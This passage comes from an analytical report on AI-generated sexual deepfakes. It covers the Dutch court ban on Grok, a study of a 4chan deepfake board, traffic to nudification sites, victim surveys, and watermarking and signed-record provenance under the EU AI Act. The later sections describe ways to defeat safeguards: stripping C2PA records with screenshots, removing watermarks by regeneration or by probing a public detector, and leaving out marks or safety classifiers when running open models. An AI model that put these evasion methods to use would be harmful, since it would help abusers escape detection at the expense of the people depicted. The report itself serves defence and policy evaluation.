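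A Dutch court moved faster than either regulator. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, went to court in February, and the Amsterdam court ruled on March 26. X and xAI said that their filters rejected illegal requests. Offlimits responded with screenshots of images made after the companies had introduced their safeguards, and the court held that the companies had not shown that their measures worked. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the order forbids the companies to generate or distribute images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. X may not offer Grok on its platform while users can still use it to make such images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

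The court's reasoning matters more than the penalty, which is small for companies of this size. The court made the supplier responsible for what its generator produces, even though other people type the requests, and required it to prove that its safeguards worked. The same order would be hard to apply to the developer of an open model.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in the week of November 23. The states claim that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak, in order to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*), and that its spicy mode was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). No court has ruled on these allegations. Clubic reports that SpaceX put its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing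 for its stock-market listing, so lawsuits may cost it more than the Dutch penalty.

### A forum that runs mostly on open models

Two weeks after X's technical block, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) of CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, began collecting posts from a 4chan board where people upload a photo and ask others to turn it into sexual material. Their paper, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, covers the 80,366 posts they gathered from January 27 to March 8, 2026.

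To find the intimate deepfakes among the pictures, they first used software to discard non-sexual images. A commercial detector then picked out fully synthetic images, and a second detector, which they trained themselves, looked for real photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing. This left 15,902 images. They added all 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-made sexual content, bringing the total to 24,105 items.

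Ordinary people appeared in 55.8% of the items and 60.3% of the videos. Cui and colleagues counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. They contrast the result with a figure of 4.7% from earlier research and conclude that abuse has shifted from famous women to people the users know.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a major marketplace in the earlier research only allowed celebrities as targets. An AI model also decided who was famous, and it was right in 88 of 100 test cases. If all of its mistakes were obscure celebrities it took for ordinary people, the true share of ordinary people would be about 44%. The requests are better evidence, because nearly three-quarters of the 16,876 on the board were for pictures of people who were not celebrities, and errors of this size would still leave a majority.

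The study also estimates which generators people used. Generators leave faint statistical traces in their output, and companies can train classifiers to recognise the traces of particular models. Cui and colleagues used a detector from the company Hive that ranks the likely source models for each synthetic image, and they assigned the image to the top-ranked model. For a video, they ran the detector on five random frames and chose the model that ranked first most often.

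By this method, Stable Diffusion models made about 42% of the fully synthetic images and Flux, a newer open model, made another 15%, so these open models together made about 57% of the images. Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, made 66.5% of the videos.

Nobody knew the real origin of the files, so the attribution's error rate on this material is unknown. The method gives a first-ranked model even when the detector is unsure. Cui and colleagues also had to leave out pictures in which AI had changed only the clothes, because the detector often took them for real photographs. Nudification apps specialise in such pictures, so the shares may not hold for their output. One cross-check supports the general result. Stable Diffusion XL and Flux were also the most common base models among the 4,216 fine-tuned variants that board users had linked to.

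More importantly, this board may not represent abuse elsewhere. People with a working nudification app don't need to ask a stranger for help, and such apps charge as little as six cents a picture. The strangers who help on the board are hobbyists with their own hardware, who would naturally favour open models. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see commercial nudification services or private groups. The board shows that open models can sustain a busy trade in intimate deepfakes without a large company's help, but not what share of all such images come from open models.

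### Scale, skill and displacement

The board produced about 590 items a day, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day by the Times' conservative count, roughly 340 times as many. The comparison understates the board's harm, since its material was sexually explicit and many of the Grok pictures showed swimwear. Still, an open model with no safeguards had been freely available for more than three years without producing anything on Grok's scale in public. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with one of the largest sexual deepfake forums, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

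Skill explains part of the difference. Most people on the 4chan board who wanted an intimate deepfake could not make one, so they waited for someone who could. The researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to an answer, though their face-matching software probably missed some. Just 61 named accounts posted a fifth of all the items. On X, by contrast, anyone could get a picture in public by typing a sentence, and people who saw it learned that they could do the same.

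A supplier's safeguards therefore matter most for people who would abuse a tool they already have but wouldn't look for another one. They have little effect on the 61 accounts, and they can't undo pictures that others have saved. They also don't rid the platform of AI sexual images. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem there extends far beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

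Nobody has measured how many of Grok's users moved to other tools when X blocked them, and the CISPA study started too late to show whether the 4chan board grew after January 14. But displacement would have to be almost complete to make the limits pointless. Even if nine out of ten of the pictures that X prevented at the height of the craze had appeared elsewhere instead, the limits would still have stopped 20,000 a day on the Times' figures, about 34 times the board's whole output. The craze would have faded at some point anyway, so the number of pictures prevented would have fallen too.

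## How is the harm measured, and what would show that mitigation works?

Nobody knows where Grok's users went after X blocked them, partly because nobody can count all intimate deepfakes, many of which never leave a private phone or chat group. Researchers therefore count material and tools on the open web, visits to nudification sites, survey answers, helpline reports and police cases, which are easier to see. Any of these counts can move in the opposite direction from the abuse itself.

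### What searches turn up

The number of deepfakes found online depends on where researchers look and what they count as a match. For *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. They got hits for 50 members, 46 of them women, and concluded that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

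The search found manipulated images still online of only eight members, all women, or about one woman member in 35. For 22 members, it found pages that put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. The largest category, with 37 members, was search results whose content the researchers could no longer find. Some of that content may never have existed, because sites use politicians' names to attract searches. All of this can hurt a woman whose name a voter types into Google, but "one in six" is not the share of women members with a known deepfake. The share who have been deepfaked could be higher than one in 35, since the search did not cover private channels.

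Two teams can also search the same place and get different results. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch victims' centre, found no apps made specifically for nudification in Apple's and Google's app stores in November 2025. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online abuse, reported that many such apps were easy to find there in March 2026. The apps might have arrived in between, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported in December 2025 that nudification tools often had apps in both stores, so the teams more likely searched differently.

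Counts of harm also depend on how hard researchers search. According to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, Meta's platforms carried more than 25,000 such ads in 2025, and an audit found at least 4,431 that had appeared since December 4, months after Meta promised a crackdown. A longer search would probably have found more. The ads also included some for services that never delivered the promised nudes. Platforms also control how much data outsiders can see. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* describes a request for public data under the EU's Digital Services Act that Apple and Google granted and X refused. The Internet Watch Foundation's counts of synthetic child abuse imagery also depend on search effort. The Grok estimates were stronger than most because the researchers could sample from a known total.

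### Visits to nudification sites

Traffic is the closest thing to a running measure of demand. Site owners don't publish their logs, so researchers use Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit a website and from where. ISD warns that Similarweb's figures indicate scale and are not precise counts. Similarweb reports both visits and unique visitors. A visit is one session on a site, while a unique visitor is counted once a month however often that person returns.

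Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, also published by ISD, started with tools they already knew and used Similarweb to find similar sites. The resulting 31 sites drew 20.7 million visits in May 2025, with individual totals ranging from 375 to almost 4 million. Indicator counted over 10 million visits to ten of the top sites in October 2025.

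For its 2026 study, ISD searched Google, Bing, Yahoo and social media, followed the links it found and checked each site by hand. It found 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, although Similarweb had no data for 21 of them. The ten largest drew 161 million visits in three months. ISD also cites the research company Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023.

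*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports the latest figure, more than 38 million visits to the ten most-visited sites in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) attributes the same number to Agora. Both articles almost certainly report one measurement, since Shultz, who led Agora's brief on the European Parliament, also co-wrote the Indicator article.

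| Period | Who counted | Sites | Monthly figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of 2023 | Graphika | 34 | Over 24 million | Unique visitors |
| May 2025 | Puglielli and Craanen | 31 | 20.7 million | Visits |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 | Over 10 million | Visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ISD | 181 | 40.1 million | Unique visitors |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | ISD | The 10 largest of the 181 | About 54 million | Visits |
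| October 2026 | Mantzarlis | 10 | Over 38 million | Visits |

The figures can't be read as a single trend, because both the lists and the units changed. Read that way, they would suggest that demand halved during 2025, quadrupled over the winter and then held steady, which may not have happened.

Indicator's own comparison is the cleanest. The ten sites it compared drew 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier, although a leading site for hosting deepfake pornography had shut down that year. Visits to one of the ten had more than doubled from their average between December and May, to almost 2 million. If the total barely moved while that site gained about a million visits, the other nine probably lost some. Users seem to have moved between tools, which would have looked like overall growth or decline in a study of any single site.

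The nearly fourfold rise in visits between October 2025 and October 2026 is probably mostly an artefact, even though both figures count monthly visits to ten sites. Indicator's 2025 list was ten of the top sites it tracked, not necessarily the ten largest, and it probably missed some very large ones. Only two months later, ISD's ten largest sites drew about 54 million visits a month, roughly five times as many, and demand is unlikely to have grown that fast. ISD also included face-swap and photo-editing sites that lacked safeguards against sexual use.

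ISD's two studies are a better comparison. Ten sites in the winter of 2025–26 drew about 2.6 times as many visits as 31 sites had in May 2025, so a longer list can't explain the increase. A broader definition of a nudification tool, or large sites that the May search missed, might explain some of it. The Grok craze that winter may also have sent people looking for similar tools. Some real growth seems likely, but its size is unknown.

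The fall from 54 million visits to 38 million, about 29%, is the only sign of a decline. In the months between, the app stores acted against nudification apps, Britain criminalised supplying the tools and the Grok craze faded. Any of these could have contributed, as could differences in which sites the two teams included. Graphika's 24 million visitors and ISD's 40 million are in the same unit, but ISD covered five times as many sites, and a person who visits three sites is counted three times.

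These comparisons support only fairly modest conclusions. Demand ran to tens of millions of visits a month in 2025 and 2026. It probably grew during 2025 and may have eased afterward.

Visit counts also don't show how many images people make, since one visitor may make fifty fakes and another none. They leave out apps, Telegram bots and open models run on home computers. Publicity distorts the figures further. Puglielli and Craanen found that requests mentioning DeepNude on a 4chan board peaked in the week after the 2019 news story about it, and that Google searches for another tool jumped when a British member of parliament called for a ban in August 2021. A new law could therefore raise traffic for a while because newspapers write about it.

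### What the sites earn

In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis published what they believe is the first estimate of the nudifier industry's turnover, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. They reviewed 85 sites by hand, combined this with data from several outside services, and estimated the total to be in the millions of dollars.

Nobody outside these businesses has seen their accounts, so an estimate like this depends on assumptions about how many visitors pay and how much. A rough check suggests a figure in the millions is plausible. ISD found that the cheapest bundles of credits cost about $10. If one in 200 of the visits that Puglielli and Craanen counted in May 2025 led to such a purchase, those 31 sites would take in about $12 million a year, or about $25 million if one in 100 did.

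Payment records would not resolve the question either. ISD tested the payment process on 28 sites and found that some card payment buttons actually settled in cryptocurrency, which makes it hard for card companies to see what the money is for. ISD also cites a much larger figure from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, of $117 million from apps that could undress people. Those apps had been downloaded 705 million times, which suggests that many were general photo tools with customers who paid for other uses.

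### Asking the victims

Surveys can reach victims who told nobody. The most detailed recent one, the Australian study *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said someone had shared sexual images of them online or by phone without their consent. Among that group, 26% said at least one incident involved AI.

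Together these answers imply that about 1.7% of Australian adolescents have had sexual images shared in an incident involving AI. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers treated "I don't know" as no, and the question leaves out fakes that someone made but never shared. But "involved AI" covers more than deepfakes, since the survey's explanation also mentioned voice changers and chatbots. The 26% is based on roughly 30 teenagers (95% confidence interval 17% to 35%). The respondents came from an online panel that sent out 39,196 invitations, and although the researchers weighted the results by age, sex and location, those who answered may differ from those who did not.

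In the survey, girls reported more online sexual victimisation overall, a category that includes adults asking for sexual talk or images. But 27% of the boys who had experienced it said that AI was involved, against 9% of the girls, or about 2.8% of all boys and 1.7% of all girls. The boys' figure comes from about two dozen cases, and some of them may involve an adult using AI to pose as someone else rather than a fake nude.

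An earlier Australian study, using data from 2021, found that 7.6% of young people had been subjected to the sharing of sexual images without consent. The 2026 rate was slightly lower, despite the arrival of nudification tools. Cubitt and colleagues consider the results consistent, given small differences in sampling. AI may have replaced some abuse that would otherwise have used real photographs, rather than adding to the total, but two surveys cannot show this.

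UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has the widest coverage. Its *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The estimate comes from household surveys by UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* describes the same result as AI being used to create "fake sexual images or videos" of children.

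In some countries the rate reached one child in 25. In a sample of 1,000, that is 40 children, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, even before allowing for household surveys interviewing people in clusters. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from the agency's research office, gives a figure of over 1.1 million children, but it covers only nine countries, so the lower number is not evidence of a decline.

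Other surveys found higher rates. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said deepfake nudes had targeted them, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite a Save the Children survey in which one in five young people in Spain said this had happened to them before they turned 18. This may not mean that children in Spain face five times the risk of children in the countries UNICEF studied, because UNICEF asked about a single year and Save the Children asked about a whole childhood. A sample that attracts people with something to report will also raise the rate. Headline figures can exaggerate the difference further by counting more than direct victims. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a politician's website summary of the Australian study, puts the figure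 at one in 25, but that includes respondents whose close friend was the victim, so several people can report the same case.

### Helplines, police and courts

UNICEF Innocenti found that less than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, and that children told no one in more than 40% of cases. The question covered every kind of online sexual abuse, but there is little reason to think children report deepfakes much more often. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, hundreds of those who sought help said the imagery was faked or manipulated. These reports are good evidence that the abuse happens and of what victims need, but poor evidence of a trend. If a school campaign raised the share of victims who contact a helpline from 0.5% to 1%, reports would double with no change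 in the abuse.

Police and court figures cover even fewer cases. A case enters the court records only if somebody reports it, officers identify a suspect and prosecutors find a law that fits. Berry's case led to a charge against one boy for fakes of nine girls. Prosecutions under a new offence also rise from zero whether or not the abuse is spreading. Some countries lack even basic numbers. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany lacks reliable data on gender-based violence online.

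### What the abuse does to people

UNICEF Innocenti found that children who had experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse were four times as likely as their peers to have suicidal thoughts and behaviours and four times as likely to harm themselves. Their anxiety levels were about 11 percentage points higher. These associations cover all such abuse, not only deepfakes, and do not establish cause. Some of the gap may exist because abusers target children who are already isolated or unhappy.

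The interviews that accompanied the surveys describe the experience more closely. A young woman from Montenegro described opening an Instagram message during a school break and finding a picture with her head on someone else's body. A Brazilian woman checked social media every week for years, looking for an intimate photo, and never found it. The photo was real, but a deepfake victim has the same reason to keep looking, and the harm of those years of searching would not appear in takedown statistics.

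Evidence on adults mostly concerns online abuse in general. Puglielli and Craanen describe symptoms of post-traumatic stress and victims who cannot work, and list job discrimination as a possible consequence of deepfakes, but they give no rates. The evidence is therefore thinnest for economic harm, and there is no good estimate of lost earnings.

Some figures exist for women in public life. Puglielli and Craanen report that online abuse made one in three women parliamentarians in Europe feel less free to speak, and that 21% did not want to run for re-election as a result. Shultz and colleagues cite HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, as finding that 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence considered leaving political work completely. Neither figure separates deepfakes from other online abuse, and neither measures how many women left. A stronger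 test would be to follow the 46 women in Agora's audit to the next European election and compare them with women of similar prominence for whom the search found nothing. Prominence would have to match because it attracts both deepfakes and other abuse.

### What would count as proof

To show that a measure reduced harm, a study needs a baseline, a denominator, a comparison group and a check for displacement.

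A baseline is a measurement of the same quantity, made in the same way, before the mitigation began. ISD has one for the app stores, where it searched with the same terms in March and June 2026 and found numerous nudification apps the first time and none the second. This is good evidence that Apple and Google acted.

The number of ads that Meta removes means little without a denominator, the number that ran. For a block on an image generator, a useful denominator is the number of attempts. ISD counted over 33,000 posts in February 2026, and over 15,000 in March, that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, at a time when Grok seemed to have stopped complying. Counting only the pictures Grok made would have missed both the continuing demand and its decline.

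A comparison group is a set of people, sites or countries that the measure did not reach, and it shows what would have happened without the measure. A displacement check looks at where users would go next. ISD found people in online communities discussing general photo editors and face-swap apps as ways to undress women. Such apps don't show up in a search for "nudify", so the empty search results in June can't show how many users switched to them.

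None of the studies described so far meets all four conditions. AI Forensics' study of the Grok limits had a baseline and a denominator but no comparison group. Indicator's repeated count of ten sites had a baseline and caught some movement between sites, but it did not separate places affected by new laws from unaffected places.

The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on December 2, 2026, offers a chance to do better. October's figures supply a baseline of 6.3 million visits from the EU and about 31.7 million from elsewhere. A researcher could then calculate:

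Relative change = (EU visits after ÷ EU visits before) ÷ (other visits after ÷ other visits before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that visits from the EU fell to 4.2 million, or 0.667 of their earlier level, and visits from elsewhere fell to 28.5 million, or 0.899 of theirs. Dividing 0.667 by 0.899 gives about 0.74, so EU traffic would be 26% lower than the trend elsewhere predicts. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a 33% drop to the ban.

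Several things could distort this calculation. Europeans who hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) would move from the EU's figure to the comparison group's, which would make the ban look more effective than it was. A site that closed everywhere because of the ban would make it look less effective, because both figures would fall. The comparison group should exclude Britain, which passed its own ban in April 2026. The researcher would also need to search for new sites each time, because a fixed list would show a fall even if every user had moved to a new site. Puglielli and Craanen found that replacements quickly appear and advertise under the names of defunct tools.

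Traffic would still not show whether fewer people became victims, and surveys large enough to show it would be expensive. If Cubitt and colleagues repeated their survey with the same number of people, the margin of error on the change between surveys would be about 0.7 percentage points. They could just about detect a halving of the 1.7% rate, a drop of 0.85 points, but would probably miss a fall of a quarter. They would also need to change the question. Someone whose images a classmate shared at 14 will still answer yes to "ever" at 17, so even if a measure stopped all new abuse tomorrow, the answers would take years to reflect its full effect. Answers to a question about the past 12 months, the period UNICEF uses, would change much sooner.

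## Can a file show that it was made by AI?

If every generator left a reliable mark in its output, researchers could count synthetic pictures far more easily, and platforms could label or block them when they are uploaded. Leading AI companies have promised such marks since 2023, and EU law has required them since August 2026. The two main techniques are a signed record attached to the file and a watermark hidden in the picture or sound itself.

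### A signed record

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The public name for the records is Content Credentials.

When a generator that follows the standard makes a picture, its software first writes statements called assertions. These might give the program's name and the time, and state that a generative model made the picture. The software then computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds it to the assertions. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with the company's secret key. The assertions, the claim, the signature and a certificate identifying the signer together form a manifest, which the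 software stores in the file.

To check the file, a viewer's software recomputes the hashes of the picture and the assertions and compares them with the recorded ones. It then uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the signature matches the claim, and checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If someone has altered the picture or the record, one of these checks fails. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the file keeps its history. On LinkedIn, users see the result by clicking a "CR" badge. According to *Can We Trust AI Labels?* by CJID, a West African journalism centre, this opens a panel showing whether generative AI was used, the software or camera, the date and the organisation that issued the credentials.

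A valid signature proves that the signer made the signed statements about a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true. A camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake.

The record is also easy to lose. Many platforms resize and compress uploads, and their software may write a new file without the manifest. Copying the old manifest to the new file would not be enough, because the new picture has a different hash. The platform would have to sign its own manifest. Some sites delete metadata on purpose, since it can reveal where someone took a photo. A screenshot copies only the pixels, so an abuser can remove the record in seconds, and other users may remove it without noticing.

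Requiring every site to keep all the information in a file's signed record could endanger the person who filmed it, if the record names them. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, asked the EU to keep personal information out of signed records by default and to let people have it removed.

### A signal in the pixels

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Google had put its watermark, SynthID, on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to the company's paper *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

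SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder, f, takes a finished picture x and adds a pattern too faint for people to notice. The decoder, g, looks at a picture and gives a score for how likely it is to contain the pattern. Engineers train the two together. In each round, software distorts marked and unmarked pictures, for example by cropping or compressing them, and the decoder has to tell which are which. If τ stands for a random distortion, training minimises

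average of [error of g on τ(f(x)) + error of g on τ(x)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε gives a tougher mark that is easier to see. The mark can also contain a message, such as which model or customer made the picture, but a longer message is harder to hide and to recover. The version that Gowal and colleagues tested, SynthID-O, holds 136 bits in a picture 512 pixels square.

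Since the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with every generator it builds and look for one kind of mark instead of dozens. But marking is a separate step after generation, which is a drawback for open models.

Detection is a statistical test because some unmarked pictures score fairly high by chance. Gowal and colleagues first score n pictures known to contain no mark. For a new picture they calculate

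p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that reports a mark whenever p is 0.001 or less will falsely flag at most about one unmarked picture in 1,000, as long as the reference pictures resemble the ones it is used on. With a similar comparison against marked pictures, the detector can also return "uncertain" in doubtful cases.

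A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked pictures will raise many false alarms on a large platform. As a hypothetical example, suppose users upload a million pictures a day and 100 of them carry the mark. The detector would find nearly all 100 but also flag about 1,000 unmarked pictures. If 10,000 carried the mark, only about one flag in eleven would be wrong. A platform can require a smaller p, but it will miss more of the marked pictures that people have edited.

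### What editing does to the watermark

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 common edits and counted how often the decoder still found the mark. They set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. One test varied the strength of each edit at random, and another used the strongest setting in a range they had chosen. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, a watermark that Meta published, which had the next-best overall result.

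| Edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, strongest | WAM, random strength | WAM, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Quality changes, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

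Everyday handling therefore seems to do SynthID little damage, although its own developers chose the edits and reported the figures. Recovering the hidden message is harder than detecting the mark. After edits of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly only about 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). Errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, which would make the true rate higher. A real system can also add spare bits to correct errors, which the test did not do.

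Someone can also remove a watermark deliberately. In a regeneration attack, they have another image generator redraw the marked picture. The new picture can look almost the same to a person but lack the faint pattern. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID withstood weak, off-the-shelf models of this kind, which leaves open how it fares against strong ones. They write that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to run on a large scale. Someone who wants to remove the mark from a single picture might still find an attack worthwhile.

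An attacker can also try to add a mark to a genuine photo so that people dismiss it as fake. Gowal and colleagues suggest checking a suspect picture against stored fingerprints of images the company's models have made, since a genuine photo with a forged mark would have no match. But storing a fingerprint of every image is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

A public detector helps people check a file, but it also lets an attacker keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. When the paper appeared, Google had given its verification service only to trusted testers. Indicator later looked for detectors from thirteen companies, and reported in August 2026 that it had found six and fooled five of them.

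### Why a missing mark proves nothing

People who run an open model on their own computers can avoid both techniques. Their software doesn't have to write a manifest, and they can leave out a watermark that a separate program adds after generation, just as Stable Diffusion's users could leave out its safety classifier. Developers can instead train a model to include the mark in every image it generates. That would identify images made by careless users, but others could remove the mark with further training or use an older model.

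A file without a mark may come from a camera, an open model, or a commercial generator that doesn't mark its output, or somebody may have removed its mark. The missing mark doesn't show which. Detectors that don't need a mark try to tell these cases apart, but they make errors.

Marking a file as AI-made also does little about the harm of being depicted in it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that many nudification tools already stamp their pictures "AI-generated" or "FAKE". It also cites a study in which labeling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people think they were less wrong.

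### Why marking may still be worth it

Marking can be useful even if some people evade it. Both the Telegram group that made the Taylor Swift pictures and Grok's users chose convenient commercial tools even though open models were available. If the large companies marked everything their tools generated, platforms could easily identify most casual fakes and save their moderators' time for the rest.

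Suppose one picture in ten on a platform is synthetic and no genuine picture carries an AI mark. If a third of the synthetic pictures have a readable mark, an unmarked picture picked at random still has about a 6.9% chance of being synthetic. If 90% have one, the chance falls to about 1.1%. But someone planning a fraud or an election fake will choose a tool that leaves no mark, so an unmarked picture that appears two days before a vote deserves much less trust than one picked at random.

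Marking genuine media helps more in that situation. If a news agency's cameras and editing software sign each photo, the agency can show that a disputed picture is the one its photographer took. This weakens the liar's dividend and doesn't require forgers to cooperate, because only people who want to be believed need to sign their pictures. However, most people's phones don't sign photos, and their old photos are unsigned too, so treating unsigned pictures as suspect would be unfair to nearly everyone, including witnesses with cheap phones.

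### What happened when auditors posted marked files

A mark helps viewers only if the generator adds it, it survives the upload, and the platform reads it and shows a label. If each of these three steps worked 80% of the time, only about half of synthetic posts would get a label.

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI images and videos. For its first audit, published in October 2025, its staff made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest was best at labeling images, with 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

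The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 and used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labeled in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google had become more consistent in attaching C2PA records. But these were easy cases, because the auditor used generators from companies that had promised to mark their output and posted to platforms that had promised to look for marks. Someone trying to deceive would avoid both, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how many harmful fakes get a label. The figures also cover only synthetic posts, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly label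 genuine photos.

One problem is that companies use different marks. Meta's generator did not seem to add C2PA records. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that the generator instead filled in an older IPTC metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images as synthetic, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally and show users nothing. These failures are much easier to fix than the deliberate removal of a watermark.

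Large totals can hide these gaps. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone in 29 days of October 2024. We can't tell whether that was most of the synthetic content there, because we don't know how much had no label. Users also seldom acted on the labels. They did so for fewer than 6 million items across all of Meta's apps, less than one for every 60 labeled items seen on Facebook.

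### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turned these promises into a legal duty. Companies that offer AI systems generating images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as synthetic. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The second date was three days ago, so nobody can yet measure how well older systems comply.

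The law doesn't specify a technique, so the details are in a voluntary code of practice published on June 10, 2026. For images, audio and video, Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes two compulsory layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Chat text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (word fragments) needs neither. Signatories must also offer a detector, generally free of charge, and explain to users the basis for its results. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) adds that marks should withstand cropping, recompression and attempts to remove them. SynthID's results suggest that marks can withstand cropping and recompression, but nobody has shown that a watermark can survive every determined attempt to remove it.

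IPTC (2026) notes that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. Fact-checkers who receive a file without metadata currently have to upload it to each company's detector. Signatories must fix this by February 2, 2027, for example with a shared method for sending queries or a public marker in the file showing which detector to use.

A European Commission (2026) list dated November 18 has 103 signatories to the section on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux. It doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or Alibaba. Those four companies still have to obey the law, but must show in another way that their marking is good enough.

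The drafters considered going further with open models. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft suggested building marks into the weights during training. When that measure was at risk of being dropped, WITNESS urged the drafters to keep it, arguing that private use of open models would otherwise carry no obligation "at any point in the chain". WITNESS proposed that developers add marks in training, that people who fine-tune a model preserve them where possible, and that download sites check for them.

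The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) largely confirm the gap. A company that offers a finished image app must mark its output, even if the app is open source. Someone who publishes only a model is encouraged, but not required, to build in marking. Businesses must put a visible label on deepfakes they publish, but private individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media are exempt. A boy who used an app to make a fake of a classmate would therefore have no duty to label it, though the app's provider would have to mark the picture. Since December 2, the EU has also banned nudification tools. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to keep the marks, so the weakest step in Indicator's audits remains largely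 voluntary.

### California's law

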